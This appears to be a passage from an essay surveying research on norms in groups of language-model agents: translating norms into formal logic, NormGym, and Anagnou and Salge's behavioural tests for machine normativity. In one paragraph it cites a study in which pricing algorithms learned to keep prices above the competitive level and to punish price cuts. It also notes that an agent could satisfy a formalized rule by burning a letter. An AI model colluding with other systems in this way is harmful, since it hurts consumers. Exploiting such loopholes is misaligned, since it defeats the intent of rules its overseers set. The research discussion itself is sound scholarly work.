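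An announced policy is easy to identify, but it is a norm only if the villagers treat it as one, so an observer would still have to compare the winning policy with how hard the villagers fish and whom they punish.

### From sentences to formulas

Wording can also make a policy hard to check. In one run, villagers controlled by the model DeepSeek-R1 proposed reducing effort to 0.6 while "allowing flexibility for those needing adjustments". By round 50 they were proposing a strict range of 0.6 to 0.65, which a program can check as G (0.6 ≤ effort ≤ 0.65). The program cannot check the earlier version until someone decides who needs an adjustment and how large it may be.

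The same paper avoids this problem in a version with simple rule-based villagers. Each villager proposes a maximum catch, and the median becomes the norm. If three villagers proposed 3, 4 and 9 fish, the limit would be 4, and any larger catch would be a violation. The language-model villagers instead decide for themselves whether someone has broken the policy, so two of them can read the same text and disagree.

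The newcomers' beliefs in *NormGym* have the same weakness. They are sentences, so the researchers needed another language model to judge whether a belief described the true norm. The true norm has a formal condition, so a program can decide whether a move breaks it.

A belief translated into a formula could be tested against the record. GPT-5.6 Sol's mistaken rule about other groups could become G (move → ¬near), where *near* means that an agent from another group is within a distance of 6. A compliance checker could then compare the formula's violations with the red crosses and reject the rule at the first violation that went unpunished. The model would still have to propose rules, but the checker would keep track of the evidence against them.

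Language models can do part of this translation. *Law And Order* translated US tax forms into code, and *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares models on turning legal text into a logic designed for rules with exceptions. In this logic, [O] marks an obligation, [F] a prohibition and [P] a permission. The charger norm and its exception for overheating could be:

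r1: charging ⇒ [F] unplug

r2: charging, overheating ⇒ [P] unplug

Rules r1 and r2 conflict when a charging robot overheats, and a separate statement that r2 is superior to r1 resolves the conflict. In Deane and Ray's Symplex, a reader would have to compare the sizes of the penalties to learn which rule takes priority. The rule format does not include deadlines, so the five-step norm would need a fact that counts steps.

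Even a correct translation can support conclusions that people would reject. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can tell what follows from an obligation or permission. In one of its examples, an obligation to mail a letter does not imply an obligation to mail it or burn it. The implication does hold in the standard logic of obligation, and this puzzle is known as Ross's paradox. Similarly, in LTL, any trace that satisfies F mail also satisfies F (mail ∨ burn). If a learner returned the second formula, an agent could comply by burning the letter.

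Some researchers would rather avoid translating norms into formal rules. Chowdhury and colleagues see it as an advantage of language models that nobody has to encode norms by hand, a requirement that has limited logical methods to simple environments. Skipping this step makes sense for a household robot that meets many everyday norms, but it is less suitable when an engineer has to show that a fleet obeys a rule, because the verdict then depends on how a model interprets a sentence.

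A translated belief can be wrong because the model's belief about the community was wrong or because the translation was inaccurate. *NormGym* could help researchers separate these errors by letting them give the translator the true norms in words and compare its formulas with the published conditions on every recorded move. Any disagreement would then come from the translation.

### Whether language models have norms

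*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that the usual definitions of a norm do not fit groups of language models. Researchers who study multi-agent systems commonly say a norm has emerged once a set share of the population has adopted a behaviour through a specified mechanism, such as learning or punishment. The required share ranges from 35 to 100 per cent. This definition works when researchers design the agents' mechanisms, but they may not know what mechanism leads language models to follow one another. Definitions based on human psychology would detect only norms that arise as they do in humans.

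Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that depend only on behaviour:

1. *Regularity.* The agents' behaviour becomes more alike.
2. *Social maintenance.* The regularity disappears when agents can no longer affect what the others act as if they care about. If it persists, it still counts if the same community maintained it earlier.
3. *Multiple equilibria.* Repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different regularities.

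Animals that all drink at the only water source fail the second test, because the landscape explains their behaviour. Trading firms that race to be fastest pass the second test, because each firm's speed affects the others' profits, but they fail the third, because the race always leads towards the highest speed that technology allows.

Under this definition, retaliation by the victim counts as social maintenance. A fleet of robots that leave each other plugged in only for fear of retaliation could therefore have a norm, provided that similar fleets sometimes settle on something else. Anagnou and Salge give the real example of a 2020 study in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with the same settings, the algorithms settled on various prices. Even if such restraint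 counts as a norm, predicting how the agents will treat newcomers still requires knowing its cause.

The size of a group of language models can affect whether it passes the tests. In one experiment, 24 agents met in pairs and chose from ten names, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. The groups settled on different names in different runs, so Anagnou and Salge count this as a norm. A follow-up study with two names per game found that above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement chose the same name, so such groups fail the third test. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the names.

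Anagnou and Salge's main criticism is that experimenters usually tell the agents what to value, here by awarding points. Such experiments show that language models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form without these instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) raises the related problem that patterns which seem to emerge between agents may simply repeat behaviour from the models' training text. This may be true of the fishing villages, since people have written a great deal about overfishing.

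Anagnou and Salge accept the objection that training is a form of social maintenance, because people reward the answers they prefer, but reply that the rewards end when training does. A habit of agreeing with others may remain, yet the agents that show it have never rewarded or punished one another for it. If they start to, the habit could become a norm of their own group.

The communities in *NormGym* have norms by that paper's own definition, but they would fail the second test. The scripted agents that comply do so because their planner excludes every forbidden move, so they would keep complying if all sanctions stopped. The norm also stays fixed while the newcomer learns it, which might not happen if the other agents were learning too.
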